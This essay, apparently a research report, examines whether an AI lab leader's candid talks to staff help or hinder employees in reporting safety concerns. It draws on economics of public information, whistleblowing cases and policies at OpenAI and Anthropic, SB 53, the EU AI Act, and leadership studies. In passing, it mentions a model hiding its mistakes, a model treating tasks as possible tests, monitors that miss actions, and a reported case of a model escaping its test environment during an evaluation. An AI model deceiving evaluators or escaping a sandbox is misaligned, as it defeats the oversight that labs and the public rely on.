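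Two economists who commented on the paper, Benjamin Friedman and Christopher Sims, objected that a central bank sets policy as well as commenting on the economy. Friedman argued that when the bank announces what it will do, the announcement ought to crowd out private guesses. Sims added that people who have to puzzle over the bank's intentions have less attention left for conditions in their own markets.

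The same distinction applies in a lab. If the chief executive announces the release date, Ruth can safely believe him because he sets it, and she no longer has to listen for rumours. But when he says the monitor works, she is in a better position to judge than he is. If he covers both in the same confident tone, he encourages her to defer to him on both.

### Eight times as precise

The 2002 paper attracted wide attention as an argument against transparency. In a reply with the same title, *Social Value of Public Information* (Svensson, 2006), Lars Svensson argued that it supports transparency. In Morris and Shin's model, a more precise public signal makes people worse off, by moving their actions further from the truth, only when α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is above zero only if people care more about matching each other than about the facts, and it peaks at one eighth,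 when r is 0.75. Each person's private information must therefore be more than eight times as precise as the public signal, or nearly eleven times if r is 0.625 or 0.875. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely, because central banks spend so much more on studying the economy than any trader does.

The condition for harm is easier to meet if the choice is between a public signal and none. The signal then leaves people worse off if α is less than β(2r − 1), which at r = 0.75 means their private information is more than twice as precise as the signal. In a further reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that when r is close to 1, a public signal must be nearly as precise as private ones to be worth having. Svensson answered that some public information always exists, so nobody faces a choice between a signal and none. The same is true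 in a lab, where staff would still have test reports and gossip if the chief executive stopped talking.

A safety engineer's information is eight times as precise as her chief executive's if her typical error is a little over a third the size of his, because precision depends on squared error. Ruth easily meets that standard on the monitoring program. She has counted the missing records and knows the failure rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, while he is relying on a summary written before the update and is wrong by five points. His larger staff doesn't help him if none of them has opened the log she read. Morris and Shin similarly observe that a corner shopkeeper can't match a central bank's forecasters but sees his own small part of the economy better than they do.

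But Svensson's condition also requires a strong wish to match other people, and Ruth has little reason to want that when anybody can check her count. She may well want others to share her doubts about the test, but a suspicion is hardly eight times as precise as results that the whole safety team has studied. The chief executive probably knows more than she does about whether to race the rival. The person most likely to meet both requirements is a specialist whose evidence is strong but hard to demonstrate. An engineer who has read thousands of the model's transcripts might be able to tell when it is treating a task as a possible test, and still be unable to convince anyone who hasn't read them.

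Svensson's reply also measures how accurately people act, but the loss that matters here is in what they tell their leaders. Ruth may do her own job better because she heard the talk, and yet tell the chief executive less that he doesn't already know. The loss of information in the 2005 model does not depend on private knowledge being eight times as precise as public information, or on r being above a half.

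Later economists disagree about how far this applies even to central banks. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against disclosure is considerably stronger when the bank also acts on the economy. Walsh (2013) found that better information always helps if the bank's disclosure policy stays the same, but that disclosing more can help or harm. In the 2005 paper, Morris and Shin acknowledge work by Michael Woodford in which more precise public information cannot do harm, because coordination is valuable in itself. Labs also gain from coordination, for instance when every team follows the same plan for shutting down a faulty model.

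### "He must know already"

Even if Ruth doesn't want to please the chief executive and is confident in her own count, she might say nothing because she assumes he has seen it. The closest evidence comes from *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019), on how employees behave when several of them know about the same problem. According to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the research consisted of a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, followed by experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. In all three studies, people were less willing to raise an issue that they thought others also knew about, feeling that somebody else could do it.

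The pattern held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. So a lab could address both staff's fear and their sense of futility and still not hear about an open secret. But Hussain and colleagues studied what people assume about their coworkers. A leader's talks could plausibly make staff assume the same about the leader, but these studies did not test that.

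If Ruth thinks there is a probability p that he already knows, her report is worth making when (1 − p) times its value to him exceeds the trouble it causes her. A report worth ten times the trouble is worth making until she is 90 per cent sure he knows, but one worth twice the trouble is worth making only until she is 50 per cent sure. This mechanism should therefore suppress reports of apparently minor faults first. It can also suppress reports of serious faults, because the worse a fault is, the more natural it is to assume that someone has already told him.

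A reassuring talk can mislead Ruth about how likely the chief executive is to know of a problem already. She knows that the monitor fails to record one action in twenty. When he says that the monitor will catch whatever the tests missed, she can't tell whether he is unaware of this or knows and considers it acceptable. But if he says that the monitor records every action, she knows that nobody has told him.

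The bystander effect also complicates the case for public admissions, which make a weakness common knowledge. This may encourage staff who were afraid to speak alone, as the threshold model implies, but those who merely find reporting a nuisance may leave it to a colleague. Admitting a fault in public should therefore work best where speaking up is dangerous, and it could reduce reporting where the main obstacle is tedium.

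### Spoiling a shared mission

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis described groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining their decisions properly. People keep their doubts to themselves, and everyone takes the silence for consent. Janis advised leaders not to reveal their preferences at the start of a discussion, which is close to the opposite of broadcasting. Laboratory experiments have since tested the effect of leaders speaking first. But Janis was describing small groups of advisers who met face to face, and an audience of 2,500 can't be close-knit in the same way.

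Tourish and Robson draw on Janis in *Sensemaking and the distortion of critical upward communication in organisations* to explain why so little criticism reaches the top. Managers tend to accept praise immediately but pick criticism apart, believing that they are being rigorous with doubtful data. Employees notice this, and they also exaggerate their agreement with superiors to win favour. Managers therefore hear a lot of agreement and only rare, mild dissent, which feeds the false consensus that Morrison and Milliken described.

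This can happen without anyone being punished. If Ruth posts her suspicion about the test, the chief executive may reply with four courteous, well-argued paragraphs on why she is probably wrong, while a colleague who writes that the talk was inspiring gets a thumbs-up. A leader who reasons well in public is likely to win such exchanges, and people watching may conclude that they shouldn't raise a doubt until they can defend it against him. Tourish and Robson suggest that managers should examine good news as strictly as bad.

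An earlier study, *Critical upward feedback in organisations* (Tourish and Robson, 2003), provides some field evidence. Tourish and Robson surveyed 146 staff at a health care organisation, interviewed 15 in detail and held six focus groups. Staff seldom gave informal feedback to those above them, and what they gave was too positive. Senior managers overestimated how much they received, did not realise it was distorted, and were unwilling to consider that it might be. The study covered only one organisation and did not compare managers who often explained themselves with those who seldom did, so it does not show that leaders' explanations caused these misjudgements.

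Employees also make excuses for not speaking up, and believing that the boss doesn't want to know can be a comfortable one. Tourish and Robson report that in repeated surveys of workplace communication, staff said they urgently wanted more information, while relatively few said they should be sending more.

Reporting a fault serves a lab's safety mission, but whether that mission protects people like Ruth depends on how the leader has described it. If he has argued for a year that the world is safer when his lab stays ahead of less careful rivals, a report that delays a release also seems to harm the mission, and the people most committed to the mission may find such a report hardest to make. They may also find it hardest to see that a report is needed. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models people who care now about how good their future looks and who choose how to interpret and remember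 public news about it. Engineers who have staked their careers on the mission have a strong reason to remember the reassuring parts of a leader's talk.

### Reasons and conclusions

In the economic models, the leader's message amounts to a single number, and staff can't see how he reached it. But Amodei says he tells staff what he thinks and why. If the chief executive of Ruth's lab says only that the model hides its mistakes 2 per cent of the time, she has to weigh his figure against her own. If he adds that the figure comes from the test she distrusts, she can see that he has no evidence against her suspicion, and she has good reason to tell him so.

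Leaders who admit how unsure they are also give staff reason to rely more on their own knowledge. In Morris and Shin's formula, if β is 1 and r is 0.8, reducing α from 1 to 0.25 raises the weight on private information from 0.17 to 0.44. A chief executive who says he is mostly guessing about the test should hear more from Ruth than one who says he is confident.

Explaining where a view comes from also helps when leaders and staff rely on the same source. In an example by Morris and colleagues, people's private information shares an error with one of the central bank's two sources. When the bank published its best estimate from both sources, people's average squared error was 0.39. When it left out the source with the shared error, this fell to 0.35, although the published figure was less precise. Svensson objected that publishing the best estimate is better under a more sensible assumption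 about the bank's information. Whoever is right, if the chief executive and nine engineers all trust the test because they read the same summary, their agreement counts as one opinion, and they can discover this only if they say what their opinions are based on.

Reasons could still crowd out what staff know. If the chief executive explains that the release depends on the rival, the tests and the monitor, an engineer who is worried about something else may decide that her concern isn't relevant. A good argument also persuades people more than a bare assertion does, even when it is wrong. A lab could test for crowding out by asking half its safety engineers to write down their concerns and estimates before a talk and the other half to do so afterwards. If the talk crowds out their knowledge, the second group's estimates should be closer to the leader's, and their notes should contain fewer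 facts that he didn't mention. If giving reasons protects against this, the two groups should differ less when he explains how he reached his view than when he only announces it.

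## The case that channels and protection matter more than talk

An employee whose chief executive speaks candidly can still lose her job for accusing her manager. Whistleblower groups and several former lab employees therefore care less about a leader's tone than about whether staff have a protected way to report concerns. An anonymous channel and a law against retaliation would still protect her if a less open chief executive took over.

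The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice she faces in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Managers take a complaint more seriously if they know the person making it could leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, who would have complained the loudest, tend to go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries and stopped complaining to the managers. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work.

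A leader whose talks inspire loyalty might therefore keep an alarmed researcher at the lab long enough for her to argue. Hirschman also saw how an organisation can tame a loyal critic. He drew on James Thomson's account of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, in which officials who doubted the war could regularly say so. The president greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Colleagues knew what the doubters would say and could discount it, while the doubters felt they had done their duty. Someone who argues with Amodei in her Slack notebook every month could end up in the same position.

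### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

In 2024, OpenAI's departing employees learned that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking about $2 million. That was 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside labs. AIWI also cites an online estimate that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI was putting a price on voice after exit. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

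Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling systems smarter than people, left in May 2024. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they needed to keep improving their safety work and that releases could wait for it. Leike's departure doesn't fit the case for channels well, because he ran a prominent team and had little need for an anonymous hotline to reach senior leaders. His complaint was about priorities, so it was mostly strategic dissent.

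On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Six of them, four still at OpenAI, did not give their names. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

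1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that people had already earned.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also take their concerns to the public if they protected trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

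OpenAI had introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, that April. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company pointed to it in its response. But the hotline's reports went to OpenAI, and the signatories wanted to be able to report to someone outside the company. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

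Companies have made the most progress on the first demand. OpenAI has removed the exit terms, and Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Companies have made much less progress on the fourth. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

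### What the labs have put in writing

OpenAI was the first of the leading labs to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and it replaced the three-page original with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. The new Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, which include weak monitoring and gaps in testing. OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line for both but then treats the two differently.

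| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No deadline |
| Process | Investigation | Review with experts, which is not a formal investigation |
| Progress | Normally an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends |
| Later check on the reporter | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some subjects | None mentioned |

If Ruth worked at OpenAI, her report that her manager had signed for a test nobody ran would probably count as a report of misconduct, because it concerns an intentional breach of safety policy. OpenAI would assign an investigator and set a timetable. Her concerns about the faulty monitor and the test would instead go to a review, in which Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. It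 can also conclude that the right people have already considered the matter, and the policy provides no way to appeal.

OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether leaders made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". A chief executive who explains his reasoning every fortnight gives staff plenty of evidence of all three. Ruth could listen to him, decide the release passes this test and stay silent, even though he has never heard the evidence behind her doubt. OpenAI does add that staff should still raise safety concerns.

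AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab and found that it at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. AIWI praised the new deadlines, though OpenAI sets them only for misconduct. It was unsure how independent the Compliance team is from executives and lawyers, and whether employees could go to court to enforce the promise of no retaliation.

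Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its public commitments on managing dangerous AI capabilities). Other misconduct is left to policies that were unpublished when AIWI reviewed the first version. Employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March, adding more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could suit Ruth, who could find out whether the skipped test might be a breach before she accuses anyone.

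A channel for reporting broken commitments covers only commitments still in force. Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy in the same month it dropped its pledge on training, and had revised it three more times by the end of May. An employee who thinks dropping the pledge was dangerous disagrees with her leaders but has no breach to report.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. In a July 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. AIWI has campaigned since that summer for labs to publish their policies, and then figures on how well the systems work. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

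AIWI is also surveying staff at six labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about what stops them from speaking up and what happens to their concerns. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it. AIWI plans a report, but no results are known so far. Respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI will not compare companies, so the report probably won't show whether staff speak up more under leaders who explain themselves often.

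### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has protected "covered employees" at AI labs, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a concern if she has reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. She can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

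Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also come from an AI model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to qualify, and that New York protects workers who report significant harm to even one person.

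Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and what they have done. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a reporter has accused. Reports therefore bypass the same levels of management that Amodei's talks do. But Ruth's lab plans to release its model in three weeks, so both the first monthly update and the quarterly briefing could come too late.

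Ruth works on testing and monitoring, so she is probably a covered employee. She would struggle to show that a monitor that misses one action in twenty could lead to 50 deaths. Her better argument is that the act requires a large lab to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the lab promised complete monitoring or a second round of testing in its framework, the faulty monitor or the skipped test may violate the act, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation. Her doubt about the test result is harder to report on either ground, and neither ground covers her view that the lab should stop racing.

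The act also forbids labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. LawAI discusses this as a rule about what companies publish, but the wording is not limited to public statements. A chief executive who knowingly gave staff a false assurance about such a risk might therefore break the law, and an employee who reported it would have some protection. It is uncertain how a court would read this provision.

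An employee who sues for retaliation need only show that her report more likely than not contributed to the lab's action against her. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. LawAI considers the maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000, too small to deter a company of this size, although damages could be higher. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, even though labs often hire them to test models.

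European law does cover contractors. Article 87 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Protection against retaliation for these reports did not apply automatically until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European AI Office runs an encrypted reporting tool and promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models on the same date, including fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). But Article 87 does not cover reports of dangers that don't breach the act.

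The EU supplements reporting channels with other measures. Under its code of practice for AI companies, signatories should remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. They should also allow staff to challenge decisions internally, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by late August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen them. Koch founded AIWI, so the article is advocacy as well as analysis.

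The proposal would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a threshold of 50 casualties or a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Congress could also weaken existing protection, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and a Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

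### How to read the number of reports

The best evidence that internal channels do some good comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees of American public companies had made through NAVEX, the supplier Anthropic also chose. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 summary of an earlier version, Welch and Stubben reported that companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements over three years.

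Companies with more reports did not have more legal trouble, which suggests that the number of reports doesn't mainly reflect how much is going wrong. But a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, so promoting a hotline might not prevent any lawsuits. Employees may also use a hotline more when they trust their leaders, in which case the result partly supports the case for candour.

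Within one lab, the count is even harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth's lab receives 10 safety reports one year and 20 the next.

| | Problems staff noticed | Share they reported | Reports | Problems left unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| Second year, if more went wrong | 80 | 25% | 20 | 60 |
| Second year, if staff spoke up more | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Second year, if both got worse | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

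Leaders see only the number of reports. In the last row, that number has doubled even though staff have become less willing to speak.

An independent audit would help. Suppose auditors in the first year find 12 problems that staff had noticed, and 3 of them are among the 10 reports. Staff therefore seem to have reported about a quarter of the problems they noticed, which puts the total noticed at about 40 (10 × 12 ÷ 3). Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is rough because the figures are so small, and a fourth match would reduce it to 30. It will also be too low if auditors look mainly where staff have already complained.

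From January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports received from covered employees. A rise in employee reports may simply mean that more staff have learned that the law exists.

A hotline that exists on paper may not work. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by making inquiries about alleged misconduct. About a fifth had obstacles that would hinder a real report, such as a disconnected phone number. Nobody is known to have tested the AI labs' hotlines this way. Such a test would cost little, and a lab could quickly fix faults like a disconnected number.

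### When staff don't use the channel

Most safety concerns probably never reach a hotline. OpenAI tells staff that it is often best to raise these concerns during normal work, because people need a lot of context to evaluate them. Ruth would probably mention the monitor to her manager or the engineer who maintains it before she thought of Compliance. If most concerns are raised this way, her team's climate affects far more reports than the official procedure does, and her leaders help shape that climate.

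Staff may also distrust the channel for the same reasons they distrust their leaders. Many of the lab employees AIWI interviewed in 2025 did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected to face subtle, indirect consequences for using it rather than dismissal. A rule against retaliation is hard to enforce against colleagues who stop inviting someone to meetings. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes deliberate isolation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

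AIWI warns that reporting internally can be risky, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal law. But that share depends partly on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95 per cent did, they would account for 95 per cent of retaliation cases even if reporting externally were just as risky. Most whistleblowers do seem to start internally. According to the SEC, about three-quarters of the whistleblowers it gave awards to had first raised their concerns internally, and in all six of AIWI's case studies of named whistleblowers, mostly from large technology companies, the person had tried internal channels first. These case studies also make internal channels look worse than they are, because a concern that a company quietly resolves rarely becomes a case study.

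Anonymity protects employees least when few others know what they are reporting, and those are the reports leaders most need. If only Ruth has compared the monitor's logs with what the model did, an anonymous message about missing records would probably identify her. She might also worry that the company would trace the message. AIWI describes press reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and documents, to work out who could have leaked information to journalists. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify people who use the Integrity Line anonymously. Hunting for leaks is also different from tracing internal reports, but an employee deciding whether to send a report may not find that distinction reassuring.

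Defenders of formal channels can reply that a channel may work even when hardly anyone uses it. Ruth's manager has more reason to listen to her if he knows she could report the skipped test to the directors, much as managers in Hirschman's account listen to people who could leave.

A chief executive who already talks to the whole company could make the reporting channel easier to trust by spending five minutes each quarter on how many reports came in, how long the lab took to answer them and what it changed as a result. If the lab published the same figures, as AIWI wants, staff and outsiders could check what the chief executive said. The figures would not show what happened to the people who made the reports, so staff would still look at who was promoted and who left.

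## Does hearing a leader's reasoning make people more willing to speak?

No known experiment has compared the number of safety reports made under chief executives who explain their thinking to thousands of employees with the number made under those who don't. Researchers have studied leaders in smaller settings, including surgeons in operating theatres, restaurant managers, and volunteers wearing a name tag marked "LEADER". Their results look contradictory unless they are sorted by what the leader disclosed: a fault ("we designed the last test badly"), a reason ("I trust this test because two teams ran it") or a conclusion ("the model is safe to release"). Each seems to have a different effect on people with something to report, and an hour-long talk can contain all three.

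### Sharing criticism

The evidence favours leaders being candid about their faults. Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, compared leaders who ask their teams for criticism with leaders who share criticism they have already received, for instance by telling the team what the board said in a performance review. In their first study, of chief executives, board members rated the top management team as psychologically safer when the chief executive either asked for criticism or shared it. This is only a correlation, and chief executives may be more forthcoming because their teams already feel safe.

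Coutifaris and Grant therefore ran a field experiment that randomly assigned leaders to share criticism they had received or to ask for criticism. A year later, sharing had made teams psychologically safer, while asking had made no lasting difference. Interviews two years later suggested that asking had worked briefly, until leaders grew defensive or failed to act on what they heard. The interviews also suggested that leaders who shared criticism had publicly committed to continuing, and that their employees became more open in return and offered criticism specific enough to use. Beasley writes in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* that many executives fear such openness will make them look weak, but employees did not think these leaders were less competent.

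Grant's explanation, in Big Think's *Share Your Flaws to Spike Psychological Safety*, is that when a leader asks for criticism, "people don't know whether you really mean it". If the leader reads out something unflattering and stays calm, people have at least seen how the leader reacts.

Amodei does something similar when he answers worries from staff surveys in his Slack channel, where everyone can see that somebody raised them. But a leader can discuss a criticism at length to explain why it is mistaken, and Coutifaris and Grant's experiment offers no support for doing so. The chief executive of Ruth's lab would come closer to the experiment if he said that staff accused him of rushing releases in the last survey, agreed that the accusation was fair, and explained what he now does differently.

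The experiment measured how safe people felt, not what they reported. That may matter less than it seems, because Sherf and colleagues found that psychological safety predicts silence much better than perceived impact does, and Ruth's unreported problems are a case of silence. A bigger difficulty is that employees reciprocated with a leader they worked with, who could hear their criticism and act on it the same week. Hardly anyone in an audience of 2,500 can reciprocate that way. A leader's personal shortcomings are also a different subject from his lab's technical ones. An engineer who hears him admit to interrupting people in meetings learns little about how he would react to a report of a broken monitor.

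Amy Edmondson, who studied psychological safety in the manufacturing teams, recommends that leaders admit in general terms that they can make mistakes. In the University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations*, she suggests saying, for example, "I may miss something. I need to hear from you." Employees already know that their leader makes mistakes, she explains: "They just don't know that you know." A company-wide talk is an efficient way for a leader to acknowledge this to everyone.

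### Explaining why

The effect of giving reasons is harder to assess, because researchers have seldom separated it from the effects of everything else a good leader does. Edmondson (2003), in *Speaking Up in the Operating Room*, came closest. She studied 16 cardiac surgery teams that were learning a less invasive way to operate, and drew on 165 interviews with surgeons, anaesthesiologists, nurses and perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. Some surgeons explained why the new technique was worth the trouble, usually by talking about patients, which gave their teams a reason to make the effort. Surgeons could also make people feel safe by playing down their rank, which they did by admitting that they made mistakes, asking for the views of other professions and not overreacting to errors.

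In one hospital, a surgeon removed a vein from a patient to use as a graft, and a nurse dropped it on the floor. The surgeon said nothing, went back and took another. Team members retold the story repeatedly.

A surgeon can do either without the other, for example by giving a moving account of what the technique will do for patients and then shouting at the nurse. Broadcasting is mostly explanation, so on Edmondson's account it should make Ruth care more about a safe release without making her feel any safer about reporting her manager. A story like the one about the vein would help with that, and employees can pass such stories on without the chief executive repeating them. If an engineer admits at question time that she deleted a week of test records, the chief executive's reply may affect people's willingness to report more than the hour he has just spent explaining his reasoning.

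Edmondson combined both habits into one measure of coaching by the team's leader, which had a correlation of 0.70 with how easily people spoke up. Teams where people spoke up more easily also tended to adopt the technique more successfully (correlations of 0.55 and 0.47). Because the measure combines the two habits, we can't tell how much the explanations contributed by themselves. With only 16 teams, a correlation of 0.70 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and Edmondson presented her results as a test of plausibility, not as proof.

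Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, studied staff at a chain of casual restaurants. They distinguished openness, meaning that a manager listens to ideas and takes them seriously, from transformational leadership, which broadly means inspiring people with a vision of change. A chief executive's talk about the mission is a fairly pure example of transformational leadership. Among 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts, both were associated with speaking up more. Detert and Burris also followed 223 shift managers for ten months. After controlling for how much each had spoken up before, they found that openness still predicted speaking up, but transformational leadership no longer did.

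These effects were modest. Leadership explained an extra 6 per cent of the variation in voice among the crew and 2 per cent among the shift managers (8 per cent without controlling for earlier voice). Even if openness explained the whole 2 per cent, a manager one standard deviation more open than average would move a typical employee only from the 50th percentile for speaking up to about the 56th. Detert and Burris suspected that the effect would be larger elsewhere, because restaurant workers unhappy with their manager can take the same job at "the store down the street". Lab researchers can often find another job too, but they may have to give up unvested shares.

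Inspiring leaders may even discourage some people from speaking up. Detert and Burris wrote that some transformational behaviours "can be perceived as both empowering and confining". In one of their graphs, shift managers with weaker performance ratings are predicted to speak up less as their general manager becomes more inspiring, although Detert and Burris did not discuss this pattern. An engineer who already worries about her standing might be reluctant to challenge a vision that everyone around her seems to share.

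Similarly, MacMillan et al. (2020) expected employees who got on well with a leader to send him more information about threats, but found that they sent less. Those who did prioritize warnings tended to hold higher rank or to be especially concerned with preventing losses at work. Morrison's review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, also reports that people speak up more as their relationship with their boss improves, up to a point, after which they speak up less. Staff who feel close to a chief executive because they have heard him think aloud for years could therefore be slower to warn him, though one-sided familiarity with someone on a stage is not much like a good relationship with a boss.

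Recent studies offer limited evidence. In *Effects of Supportive Leadership Behaviors on Employee Satisfaction, Engagement, and Performance*, researchers briefly trained leaders at a large corporation to encourage and value their employees' efforts, then observed them in a real meeting. Employees of the trained leaders reported higher satisfaction (by 0.28 standard deviations) and engagement (by 0.18) during the meeting. A leader's manner can therefore improve people's mood within one meeting, but people in a good mood may still keep problems to themselves. More encouragingly, a 2026 study by Tschan and colleagues found that surgical staff felt better informed and more confident to speak up after their hospitals introduced structured briefings during operations. The study compared staff before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time could explain some of the difference.

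### Taking up the time

The most alarming results concern leaders who talk a lot. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments with small teams whose members each held different information. To make some leaders feel powerful, the researchers had them write a few sentences about a time they had power over someone. The teams then climbed a simulated Mount Everest, tried to solve a murder mystery or chose a chief financial officer.

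| Task | Teams | Leader's share of the talking, if made to feel powerful | Leader's share otherwise | Success with a powerful-feeling leader | Success otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everest (five members, some with an added observer) | 20 | 33% | 19% | 59% of goals reached | 76% of goals reached |
| Murder (three members, leader named) | 24 | 42% | 33% | 25% of teams correct | 75% of teams correct |
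| Hiring (four members, no reminder) | 18 | 35% | 24% | No team correct | 56% of teams correct |

Leaders who had not written about power took roughly an equal share of the talking time (a fifth, a third or a quarter, depending on team size). Leaders who had written about it took nine to fourteen percentage points more, and their teams did far worse. Their team members also rated either the leader or the team's discussion as less open.

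The murder mystery experiment is the most directly relevant to hidden defects. Each team had 45 clues that everyone knew and eight that only one person knew, and members had to pool those eight to identify the murderer. Under a leader who felt powerful, members reported learning 4.2 of the eight, compared with 5.4 under other leaders. The leaders who felt powerful talked more, though none had announced a favourite suspect in advance.

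Tost and colleagues also gave the writing task to people without a leader's name tag. Team-mates still found them slightly more domineering, but they talked no more than anyone else and their teams did about as well as the rest. Apparently team-mates deferred only to someone with a title. In the hiring experiment, the effect also disappeared when leaders were told that every member had something unique to contribute and that hearing everyone's views could be critical. With this reminder, leaders who felt powerful took 28 per cent of the speaking time and those who did not took 26 per cent. In both groups, 50 to 60 per cent of teams chose correctly.

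A chief executive could easily give himself the same reminder by writing at the top of his notes that somebody in the audience knows a fact that would change his mind. But a talk to thousands differs from a team discussion because nobody expects equal speaking time and the audience doesn't have to reach a decision before it leaves. The experiments apply better to a smaller meeting where ten people decide whether to release a model, particularly if the chief executive has just been applauded for an hour.

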